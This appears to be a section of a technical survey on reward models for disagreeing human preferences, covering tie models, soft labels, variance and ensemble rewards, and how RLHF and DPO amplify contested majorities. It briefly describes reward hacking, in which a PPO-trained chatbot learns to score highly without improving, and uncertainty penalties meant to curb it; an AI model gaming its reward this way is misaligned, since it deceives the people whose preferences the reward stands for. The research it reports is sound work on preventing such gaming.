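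The formula for B winning is the same as for A, with the sign of $m$ reversed. If $\theta$ is 1, ties never happen and the model reduces to the ordinary one. In random utility terms, a person feels a momentary difference between the answers, equal to the margin plus a random part, and picks an answer only if that difference is larger than $\ln\theta$ in either direction. With a margin of zero, the chance of a tie is $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, which is one third for $\theta = 2$ and two thirds for $\theta = 5$.

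Liu and colleagues ask what goes wrong when a team forces people to choose. They assume that people who see a tie then pick at random. A's vote share becomes its probability of winning plus half the probability of a tie, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares learns the margin

$$\hat m = m + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-m}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-m}}$$

The added term always pulls the margin toward zero, by at most $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$.

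| True margin | Learned margin, θ = 2 | Learned margin, θ = 5 | Learned margin, θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.60 |

The bias never changes which answer is ahead or affects evenly split pairs, but it makes weak preferences look weaker. With $\theta = 5$, it shrinks a margin of 1 by 42% but a margin of 3 by only 28%.

The result depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that people with a slight leaning ignore it when forced to choose. If they follow it instead, A wins whenever the momentary difference is above zero, and A's share is exactly what the ordinary model predicts for the true margin, so there is no bias. Laboratory experiments on repeated choice don't settle which is closer to the truth for texts, but a team could test this by asking people who mark a tie to choose anyway. If their choices split 50 to 50 even on pairs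 where one side leads among the other voters, the assumption holds.

Their experiments offer modest support for the correction. They applied it to HH-RLHF, which has no recorded ties, using a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons and treats the model's own probabilities as rewards. With a very small language model, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53% without the correction to 60% with $\theta = 5$. With a larger one, the corrected version won 56% of decided comparisons under one language model judge and 54% under another.

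Liu and colleagues then had two language models mark ties in HH-RLHF. One found 847 among more than 160,000 pairs and the other found 3,553. Training with the tie formula helped more as the share of tied pairs in the training set grew. But the two models' counts differ by a factor of four, which makes them a weak basis for estimating $\theta$, and no person marked any of these ties.

Using a single $\theta$ for all pairs also discards the most useful information in tie votes, which is whether a pair is a near-tie or divides the population. If two pairs both have a margin of zero, the model must predict the same proportion of ties for each, even when most people call one pair a tie and the other gets no tie votes but an even split between its two answers.

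### Strength from agreement and response times

Another way to learn more from each comparison is to rank comparisons by how strong the preferences seem. *ResponseRank* does this with any signal of strength, such as response time or the level of agreement between annotators. It compares the signal only within groups where it can be compared fairly, such as choices by the same annotator, because some people respond faster than others.

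Each group becomes a ranking of comparisons, from strongest to weakest, with an artificial item of strength zero at the bottom. The model's estimate of strength is the margin in favor of the winner. Suppose a group has two comparisons with winners' margins $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the signal suggests that the first preference is stronger. The model gives this ranking the probability

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

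and training makes it as large as possible. Margins of 1.7 and 0.5 give the ranking a probability of 42%. If the two margins were swapped, the probability would be 17%, even though both winners would still be ahead. So the loss rewards a model for getting the order of the strengths right as well as the winners. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so comparisons without any signal of strength can go into the same training run.

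On simulated choices, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. The simulation made response times shorter for stronger preferences, which is the method's main assumption, so the result shows that the method works if that assumption is true.

*ResponseRank* repeated each training run on 30 different splits of MultiPref and tested the models on RewardBench 2. Rankings based on agreement between the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched its final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Rankings based on whether annotators had called their preference slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Rankings based on annotators' actual response times performed poorly, probably because the annotators also had to rate several qualities and write justifications, so the recorded times include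 much more than the choice itself.

The benefit from agreement data is partly a reason to keep individual votes, which soft labels also use. The main comparison had no soft-label model, so it doesn't show that ranking the pairs works better than training on their vote shares. Even random rankings improved accuracy over the main Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's own test set, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. They did not help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain there must come from the agreement data.

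Like a soft label, a ranking by agreement teaches the model to give contested pairs a small margin. It also discards tied votes. The model still outputs one score per answer, so you can't tell from the scores why people were split.

### A mean and a variance from graded votes

Votes alone cannot fix the size of a variance, but Zhang and colleagues get around this by using more of what annotators recorded. Their model gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards. As in Thurstone's law, the difference between two answers has the mean and variance

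$$\mu_A-\mu_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

They then divide the range of differences at fixed points. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything above 1.5 as a significant preference. The loss compares the predicted probability of each kind of vote with the share of annotators who cast it.

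The fixed points set the scale on which the model measures the difference between two answers. Suppose two answers have equal means. If their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 13% will call a tie and 31% will significantly prefer each answer. The ordinary vote share is 50% in both cases, but the first looks like a near-tie and the second like a divided population. Distinguishing them this way relies on annotators meaning roughly the same thing by "significant".

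Zhang and colleagues set the correlation $\rho$ in proportion to the share of annotators who marked a tie, assuming that people judge similar answers alike. They can do this only in training, because new pairs have no recorded ties. For new pairs, the model outputs the two means and the two spreads.

A simpler model from the same paper, trained on HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5, predicts what share of people will give each score. To find divisive answers, it multiplies the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s, which gives a high value only if both extremes are common. The mean-and-variance model instead flags pairs whose means differ little compared with their spreads.

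| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Shares of five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

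AUROC measures how well each model picks out pairs with significant preferences on both sides, and 0.5 is chance. The third row uses the loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences. Adding that information raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on both datasets, a bigger improvement than in detection.

About 55 of the 500 MultiPref pairs are divisive, so 0.62 is nearly three standard errors above chance. The model has therefore learned something about disagreement, but it is a weak detector. Suppose its scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for divisive pairs as for the rest. If a team flags the 11% of pairs that look most divisive, about one flagged pair in five will be divisive, compared with one in nine if it flagged pairs at random. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, because four votes are often too few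 to classify a pair correctly.

### Fixing the variance with two thresholds

Fang and colleagues use a different source of units. In addition to comparisons, they use labels that show whether an answer, judged alone, is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. This amounts to sorting answers into bad, normal and good. If readers' values for an answer have mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of readers who place it above threshold $\tau_k$ is

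$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Let $z_k$ be the point on the normal curve that corresponds to $q_k$. Two thresholds give two equations, $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting one from the other removes $r$:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

With thresholds of 0 and 1, if 93% of readers put an answer above the low threshold and 7% put it above the high one, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are about 1.48 and −1.48, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.34. If the shares for another answer are 60% and 40%, the mean is again 0.5 but the standard deviation is 1.97. Readers choosing between these two answers would split evenly, but 86% find the first one acceptable and unremarkable, while 40% call the second one bad and 40% call it good. One threshold would not be enough, because many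 combinations of mean and standard deviation put the same share of readers above it.

The thresholds apply to all prompts, so they also put answers about travel and marriage on one scale. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, with a weight of 0.1 on the threshold-label loss in the main experiments. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates of both quantities converge to the true values as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets. A large number of comparisons therefore cannot make up for very few threshold labels. In a simulation where they knew the true means and spreads, their method recovered both, unlike a model trained only on comparisons.

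They had no human threshold labels for real answers, so they took scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, or from two DeepSeek language models that graded each answer on six qualities. They set the thresholds so that a quarter of the answers scored below the low one and a quarter above the high one. The table gives accuracy for the reward models with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | RewardBench, trained on MultiPref | RewardBench, trained on HelpSteer2 | PPE-P, trained on MultiPref | PPE-P, trained on HelpSteer2 |
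|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 87.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no thresholds | 78.3% | 88.2% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| Thresholds from Skywork | 82.9% | 88.0% | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 88.8% | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 87.6% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

The thresholds improved results a lot on RewardBench with MultiPref, but by at most about 1.5 percentage points elsewhere in the table. In tests with a smaller model, half the threshold labels gave most of the benefit.

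Some of the improvement probably comes from copying a better model. Skywork's model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so its labels say a lot about which answers are good. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores only 81.7% alone, and the model trained on its labels and MultiPref's votes reached 83.1%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same extra labels would show how much the variance itself contributes, but the comparison did not include one.

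A deeper problem is that the size of the variance partly measures how hard the outside model is to imitate, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty than to disagreement between people. The proof assumes that threshold labels vary from reader to reader, so that a divisive answer is sometimes "good" and sometimes "bad". A single outside model gives each answer one fixed score, and so one fixed pair of labels. If the reward model could predict those labels perfectly, training on them would not favor a wide spread for any answer. In practice it can't, and it uses wide spreads where its predictions of the labels are uncertain. The votes still affect which answers get wider spreads than others, but they cannot correct the overall scale.

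Fang and colleagues show that the thresholds weaken the correlation between the estimated means and spreads. They take this as a sign that the model has separated quality from uncertainty. A direct test would be to check whether people disagree more about answers with wide spreads, as Zhang and colleagues did for their own models.

The team also used the reward models to improve a chatbot with 1 billion parameters. In the best-of-N method, the chatbot writes up to 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the chatbot itself so that its answers get higher rewards. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, then judged both methods' answers to 500 new prompts.

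Reward models with threshold labels picked better answers than the others in the best-of-N test. Under PPO, the models trained on majority labels and the mean-and-variance models without thresholds soon made the chatbot's answers worse, because the chatbot learned to score highly without improving (reward hacking). The models with thresholds gave stable results throughout.

Best-of-N also improved when Fang and colleagues replaced the mean with a low percentile of each answer's distribution. For a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, percentile $q$ is $r + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,s$, so the tenth percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. Penalizing spread in this way seems to protect against answers that the reward model overrates. But the judge was another single-score reward model rather than a group of people, so the test could not detect any loss to readers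 who like a divisive answer.

### An ensemble that votes like the population

Instead of giving each answer a spread, a team can train several reward models that disagree with each other as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) defines what this requires. Each member $j$ of the ensemble has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's predicted share for A is the total weight of the members that score A above B:

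$$\hat p(A,B) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true vote share is at most $\varepsilon$. The ensembles that estimate epistemic uncertainty have a different purpose, since their members should all agree once they have enough data. Here the members should keep disagreeing wherever people do.

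Unlike independent spreads, an ensemble can represent choices like those of Raiffa's traveler. Every member can rank Paris with the extra $20 above Paris alone, while half rank both above Rome and half rank Rome above both. Similarly, members can disagree about a style of answer but agree that typos make it worse.

The paper proves four theorems about such ensembles:

- **Difficulty:** no fast algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even with exact vote shares for a single prompt, unless a famous conjecture in computer science (that P differs from NP) is false.
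- **Size:** a number of members proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. With 25 members, like a panel of 25 voters, the typical error can be as low as 10 percentage points.
- **Outliers:** in a well-calibrated ensemble, members that disagree with people far more often than the best single reward model does can have only limited weight, and a team can remove them at a limited cost in calibration.
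- **Generalization:** with enough pairs, an ensemble that fits the training votes well will also fit votes on new pairs. Larger ensembles need more pairs.

The outlier theorem offers little protection when people disagree a lot. A member is an outlier if it disagrees with people more than $\beta$ times as often as the best single reward model does, plus a small allowance. The theorem limits the total weight of outliers to $1/(\beta-1)$. On MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best single model disagrees with a random annotator about 37% of the time. Limiting outliers to half the total weight requires $\beta = 3$, so an outlier would have to disagree with people more than 111% of the time, which is impossible. A perverse member could therefore remain in the ensemble without breaking the guarantee.

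In practice, the team trains the ensemble's members one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the first member ranks A higher. The ensemble now predicts 100% for A, 40 points too high, so training pushes the second member toward B. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two members then reproduce the vote exactly. The team readjusts all the weights after adding each member.

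The experiment used ensembles of up to eight members on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. Two to four members were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts more closely than any single reward model could, and the improvement leveled off at about six. Members also ranked sets of 100 answers differently.

However, the comparison treats a single reward model as if it predicted that everyone would vote for the answer it scores higher. If 60% of people prefer A, the best such prediction is 100%, with a squared error of 0.16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60%, with no error. Even always predicting 50% gives a squared error of 0.01 on this pair, and it beats the all-or-nothing prediction whenever the majority is smaller than 75%. The experiment therefore shows that the votes of several reward models can split roughly as people's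 votes do, but not that they predict vote shares better than one model trained on soft labels.

Calibration also doesn't show why people are split. The formula counts only which answer each member scores higher, so when the vote is even, half the members will favor A whether people are nearly indifferent or sharply divided. The members also don't correspond to real groups. If two pairs both split evenly, one calibrated ensemble could have the same members favor the longer answer in both, and another could have different members do so. Vote shares can't show which ensemble resembles the population, but votes by the same people on both pairs would. The paper acknowledges that it can only find an ensemble that fits the vote shares.

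### A full distribution of scores

A mean and a variance describe a divided population poorly. If an answer is worth 2 to half its readers and −2 to the other half, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 2. A normal distribution with those values places 38% of readers between −1 and 1, though no reader's score falls in that range. The five-score model of Zhang and colleagues can represent two groups, but only with scores in steps of one point.

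Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, remove these limits by borrowing a technique from image generators. In training, they take a known reward $r_0$, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$, and have a small network predict the noise from the mixture

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original reward remains. The network also sees a summary of the prompt and answer from a fixed language model. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. To score a new answer, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a reward is left. Different starting points lead to different rewards, so many repetitions produce a distribution that can have any shape. A developer can then use its mean, its variance or a low percentile.

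One version of the model trained on 569,000 answers with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Another trained on 273,000 pairs of answers labeled only with the winner. These pairs have no known rewards, so Wang and colleagues assign 0.5 to the winner and -0.5 to the loser. They also use a Bradley-Terry loss to push the winner's reward above the loser's.

Assigned rewards limit what the second version can learn about disagreement. If answers of a certain kind win half their comparisons, half their targets are +0.5 and half are −0.5, so the model would naturally learn a distribution with two peaks. The targets are the same whether the voters had two opposing tastes or each chose on a whim, so two peaks in this version are not evidence of two groups. Ratings from several people on the same answer would be better evidence, because people who find an answer mediocre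 can rate it that way.

Wang and colleagues report that their model equals or beats other designs on five benchmarks when all use the same data and language model. They also compared its distributions with repeated human annotations, a more relevant test than benchmark accuracy, and found that the distributions became more clearly multi-peaked as people disagreed more. Using the model as the reward in RLHF also improved the resulting chatbots.

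The model still draws a reward for each answer separately. It can show that readers are divided about each of two answers, but not whether the same readers like both. An ensemble can express that, but it requires training several reward models.

### What each output can express

The table compares the outputs by what they can represent in principle and by what experiments have shown with votes or ratings from people.

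| Output | What it can distinguish | Data it needs | Results on real disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, with soft labels | Close votes from lopsided ones | Several votes on each pair | Usually better calibrated than with majority labels, but no better at detecting diverging pairs |
| One score and a fixed tie threshold | The same, with a prediction of how often people call a tie | Votes with a tie option | None, because language models marked the ties |
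| One score, with ranked strengths | Strong average preferences from weak ones | Agreement, stated strength or response times | Agreement improved accuracy, but response times did not |
| Mean and variance, with graded votes | Near-ties from divided populations | Ties and strengths from several people | Weak detection of divisive pairs (AUROC 0.58 to 0.62) |
| Shares of five scores | Near-ties from divided populations, including two opposed groups | Ratings of each answer by several people | Somewhat better detection on one dataset (AUROC 0.65) |
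| Mean and variance, with two thresholds | Near-ties from divided populations, on one scale for all prompts | Threshold labels from several people | Higher accuracy with labels from other models, but no test of whether the variance tracks disagreement |
| Ensemble with calibrated votes | Close votes from lopsided ones, and splits over style from agreement over details | Several votes on each pair | Closer to vote shares than any all-or-nothing model |
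| Full distribution | Any pattern of values for one answer, including several groups | Ratings of each answer by several people | More distinct peaks where annotators disagreed more |

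## Policy optimization: what a model learns from a contested pair

A reward model can predict a 60-to-40 vote exactly, and a chatbot trained with it can still give the more popular answer 98% of the time. Policy training amplifies small margins by an amount that depends on a setting unrelated to the votes.

### How training amplifies a margin

Policy training has two aims: to raise the scores of the policy's answers and to keep the policy close to the model it started as. For one prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the policy's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ the starting model's probability, and $r(y)$ the score. Training maximizes

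$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight of the penalty is $b$.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. For each unit moved, the expected score rises by the reward margin $m$, and the penalty rises by $b\left(\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$. If the gain were larger than the cost, moving more probability would improve the policy. If it were smaller, moving some back would. At the optimum the two are equal, which gives

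$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times e^{m/b}$$

If the reward model is calibrated, $e^m$ equals the vote odds, so training multiplies the policy's starting odds by the vote odds raised to the power $1/b$. With $b = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. A 60-to-40 vote has odds of 1.5, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58, so a policy that started with equal odds ends up choosing A 98% of the time.

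| Vote share for A | Policy gives A, b = 1 | Policy gives A, b = 0.1 | Policy gives A, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Calibration alone therefore does not keep a policy balanced. Even if the policy starts with equal odds for both answers, it reproduces the vote only if the weight $b$ is 1 or the vote is exactly tied, and developers often choose much smaller weights. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) cites earlier work that found 0.1 best in most settings for a closely related kind of training.

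An exact tie is also fragile, because reward models make errors. With 100 votes on an evenly split pair, the standard error of the margin is 0.2. At $b = 0.1$, an error of that size multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or 7.4, so the policy gives one of two equally popular answers 88% of the time.

Only the ratio $m/b$ matters, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $b$ by ten. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes rescaling the scores as common practice, but a team that does this without adjusting $b$ also changes the amplification. The paper also points out that developers usually stop training after a few passes over the prompts. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, so a real policy may be less lopsided than the table suggests.

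The size of the margin doesn't affect best-of-N selection. Suppose a chatbot writes four answers, each equally likely to be A or B, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. At least one of the four is A 94% of the time, and the reward model then picks A whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. A reward model that ranks all answers correctly is therefore always optimal for best-of-N, however badly calibrated it is, as Razin and colleagues prove.

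Some reinforcement-learning algorithms also discard the size of the margin. GRPO, in its original form, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the group is A and half is B, the higher-scoring answers get +1 and the others get −1 for any margin above zero.

### Preference collapse

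*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme outcome in which a policy almost never gives the answer that a minority prefers. In the paper's simplest example, which has no KL penalty, 51% of people prefer one answer and the reward model scores it slightly higher. The policy with the highest expected score then gives that answer every time.

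When there is a penalty, they trace the collapse to the starting model. They focus on $b = 1$, where training multiplies the starting odds by the vote odds without amplifying margins. If the starting model favors B 99 to 1 and 60% of people prefer A, the trained policy gives A only 1.5% of the time.

To see how unbalanced starting models are, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities of the two texts. One text was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If each of these is one half, ten extra words or fragments make a text about 1,000 times less probable.

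This comparison probably overstates the imbalance. A long answer can make the same point in many different wordings, so a tiny probability for one wording does not mean that the model rarely takes that side.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\big]$$

Moving a little probability from B to A now raises the reward by $m$ and the penalty by $\ln\pi(A)-\ln\pi(B)$, per unit moved. At the optimum these are equal, so the policy's odds of A over B are $e^m$, the odds of the vote. The starting model no longer affects these odds. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching and prove that, apart from terms that don't change the optimum, no other penalty of this kind achieves it.

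The basic version produced gibberish from OPT-1.3B because this objective leaves some probability on every sequence of words, and nearly all sequences are meaningless. The model's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable its text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. The team therefore applied the entropy bonus only to text that the starting model already gave a reasonable probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

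The measure of success was the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled answers and the reward model's predicted preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. The revised method lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A large mismatch remains. For example, a policy that gives one of the two answers all the probability has a divergence of 1.57 if the reward model predicts that only 21% of people prefer that answer.

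The method also had side effects on Llama-2-7B. The average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or word fragments), which makes sense because longer texts are less probable and so receive a larger bonus. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The paper's measure of entropy, which the bonus should increase, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

Matching the votes on individual texts does not guarantee matching the split between points of view either. If a model can express view A in three ways and view B in only one, and all four texts have the same score, a policy that matches the votes will express A 75% of the time.

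### Should a policy match the vote?

Xiao and colleagues argue for matching with the example of a restaurant chain that asks a chatbot whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a chatbot that always names the more popular dish would hide the split. But a chatbot that recommends the vegan dish in 10% of conversations also hides it, because the chain sees only one conversation. An answer that states the percentages would serve the chain better.

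A stronger argument for a matching policy is fairness over many conversations. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that always gives A never gives the second group the answer they want. A matching policy gives it to them 40% of the time.

Fewer users get their preferred answer when a policy matches the split in preferences than when it always gives the majority's answer. If 60% of users prefer A, always giving A satisfies 60% of them, while giving A 60% of the time satisfies $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%. The loss is only about one percentage point for a 51-to-49 vote, and it peaks at 12.5 points for a 75-to-25 vote. Variety therefore disappoints few additional users on the most contested pairs, and if people find the two answers about equally good, hardly anyone minds which one they get.

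Matching makes little sense when the minority is mistaken. If 20% of annotators overlook a false claim, a matching policy will make that claim in a fifth of its answers. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. To follow this advice, a developer has to know why people disagreed, which vote shares do not show.

The case for variety is much stronger if users can see several answers. The table assumes that 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, and shows how many would find their preferred answer among independent samples from the policy.

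| Policy | One answer | Two answers | Four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 52% | 76% | 93% |
| A and B equally often | 50% | 75% | 94% |

Cai and Zheng (2026) develop this idea for any number of answers in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*. In their setup, a policy that gives $k$ answers wins if a random user likes at least one of them as much as a rival policy's single answer. Their main theorem shows that the right policy can guarantee a win rate of $k/(k+1)$ against every rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guaranteed rate is 50% with one answer, 67% with two and 80% with four.

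The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players. Each player submits an answer, and the player whose answer the user likes best wins. If all players use the same policy, each wins $1/(k+1)$ of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching policies, so a rival who faces $k$ copies of the equilibrium policy wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. Methods that aim for the majority's favorite lack this guarantee, because the extra answers may be copies of the first. However, users have to read several answers and pick one. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small extra model could choose for them, but it would need to know something about each user's tastes.

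A third answer may serve both groups better than either of the original two. Suppose A is worth 3 to half of readers and −3 to the rest, B is worth the reverse, and a compromise C is worth 1 to everyone. A's supporters choose C over A 12% of the time and its opponents do so 98% of the time, so C wins 55% of comparisons with A, and likewise with B. A policy that starts with equal odds of giving each answer ends up giving C 38% of the time with $b = 1$ and 79% of the time with $b = 0.1$. The amplification that removes a minority's answer from a contested pair therefore also helps a policy settle on a compromise, provided that the policy sometimes produces one and the reward model has learned its value. For the road trip, C might be a short summary that mentions the route. Some requests leave less room for compromise, such as when a chatbot must either give instructions or withhold them.

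### Training directly on preferences

Some developers skip the reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they rearrange the formula for the best policy so that the policy's own probabilities supply the margin:

$$m = b\left(\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$$

They then train the policy with the Bradley-Terry loss on people's choices. If the data contain only a winner for each pair, the loss $-\ln\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows. Cho and colleagues credit Azar and colleagues with showing in 2024 that this pushes the margin up without limit. The policy's probability of giving the losing answer approaches zero however large $b$ is, so the penalty for leaving the starting model stops working. Even a single vote on a pair that splits people 51 to 49 can have this effect if nothing else in the data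 opposes it.

A soft label keeps the margin from growing forever. For a 60% vote share for A, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. But with $b = 0.1$, that margin still moves the policy from equal odds to 98% for A, which amplifies the 60% majority.

Cho and colleagues calculate soft labels from vote counts. If A has $v_A$ votes and B has $v_B$, the target is

$$\frac{v_A + c}{v_A + v_B + 2c}$$

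where $c$, which they set to 1, pulls small samples toward 50%. A vote of 15 to 14 gives a target of 52%, and 101 to 9 gives 91%. This also solves the problem of unanimous votes, for which no finite margin fits best. The 22-to-0 vote on the married-man pair would have a target of 96%, or a margin of 3.1.

They tested the method on Reddit comments, using each comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one) as its number of votes. A comment can score higher just because more people saw it, so these scores are a poor substitute for head-to-head choices. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on prompts from outside the training data.

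| Training method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, winner only | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| DPO, same soft label of 70% for every pair | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| DPO, soft labels from votes | 57.1% | 55.4% |

With LLaMA 7B, ordinary DPO made the answers worse, and its margins kept growing during training. Labeling every pair 70% raised the win rate by 19 points, so most of the improvement came from limiting the margin. Using the votes added another 3 points, which could be chance. With Pythia, the constant label did worse than ordinary DPO, and using the votes did better than ordinary DPO by about one point, which is less than the standard error.

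*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead multiplies the margin by $2p-1$ inside the logistic function, for a vote share $p$ of at least one half, so the loss becomes $-\ln\sigma\big((2p-1)m\big)$. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the margin up (positive) or down (negative) once the margin has reached 1.

| Vote share for A | Winner only | Soft label | Geometric averaging |
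|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Soft labels pull the margin of an evenly split pair back to zero, which treats the split as evidence that the answers are equally good. Geometric averaging gets no training signal from such a pair, so the pair's margin changes only through what the policy learns from other pairs. When 60% of people prefer one answer, geometric averaging pushes the margin up more gently than ordinary DPO does, but it has no finite target and never pulls the margin back.

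The experiments favored geometric averaging. On a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a movie, a small version of the language model PaLM 2 wrote plans that beat GPT-4's 66% of the time after ordinary DPO, 36% with soft labels and 72% with geometric averaging. The differences were much smaller on summaries and chatbot answers. Soft labels did worst on the plans even though they gave the best average accuracy at predicting which of two plans the judge preferred. According to the paper, this happened because fitting preferences and generating text are different goals.

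These results are weak evidence about divided populations, because a larger version of PaLM 2 both supplied the soft labels and judged the results. A label of 60% recorded that one model's uncertainty, and a policy won by matching the model's majority verdict. The team also generated answers at a temperature of zero, so the policy always chose the most likely next word. Even a policy that matched the votes perfectly would therefore give the same answer every time.

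### Two reasons to penalize uncertainty

To limit reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors, developers can use a reward model that outputs an uncertainty $u$ along with the reward $r$. They then train the policy on $r - \lambda u$ instead of $r$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty's effect depends on which kind of uncertainty $u$ measures.

Epistemic uncertainty is high for answers unlike any in the training data, and the reward model is likely to make large errors on them. Penalizing this uncertainty keeps the policy to answers similar to those in the training data, and the penalty shrinks as annotators label more of the new answers.

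If $u$ measures disagreement between readers, more data will not remove the penalty. In the college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant raises an answer's average value by 1.2 but adds a standard deviation of 4.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is 2.2, which is larger than the gain, so the policy learns to leave the grant out. A developer might accept such a penalty when an answer that pleases most readers could seriously harm a few. That is a judgment about whose preferences should count, which evidence about the reward model's accuracy cannot settle.

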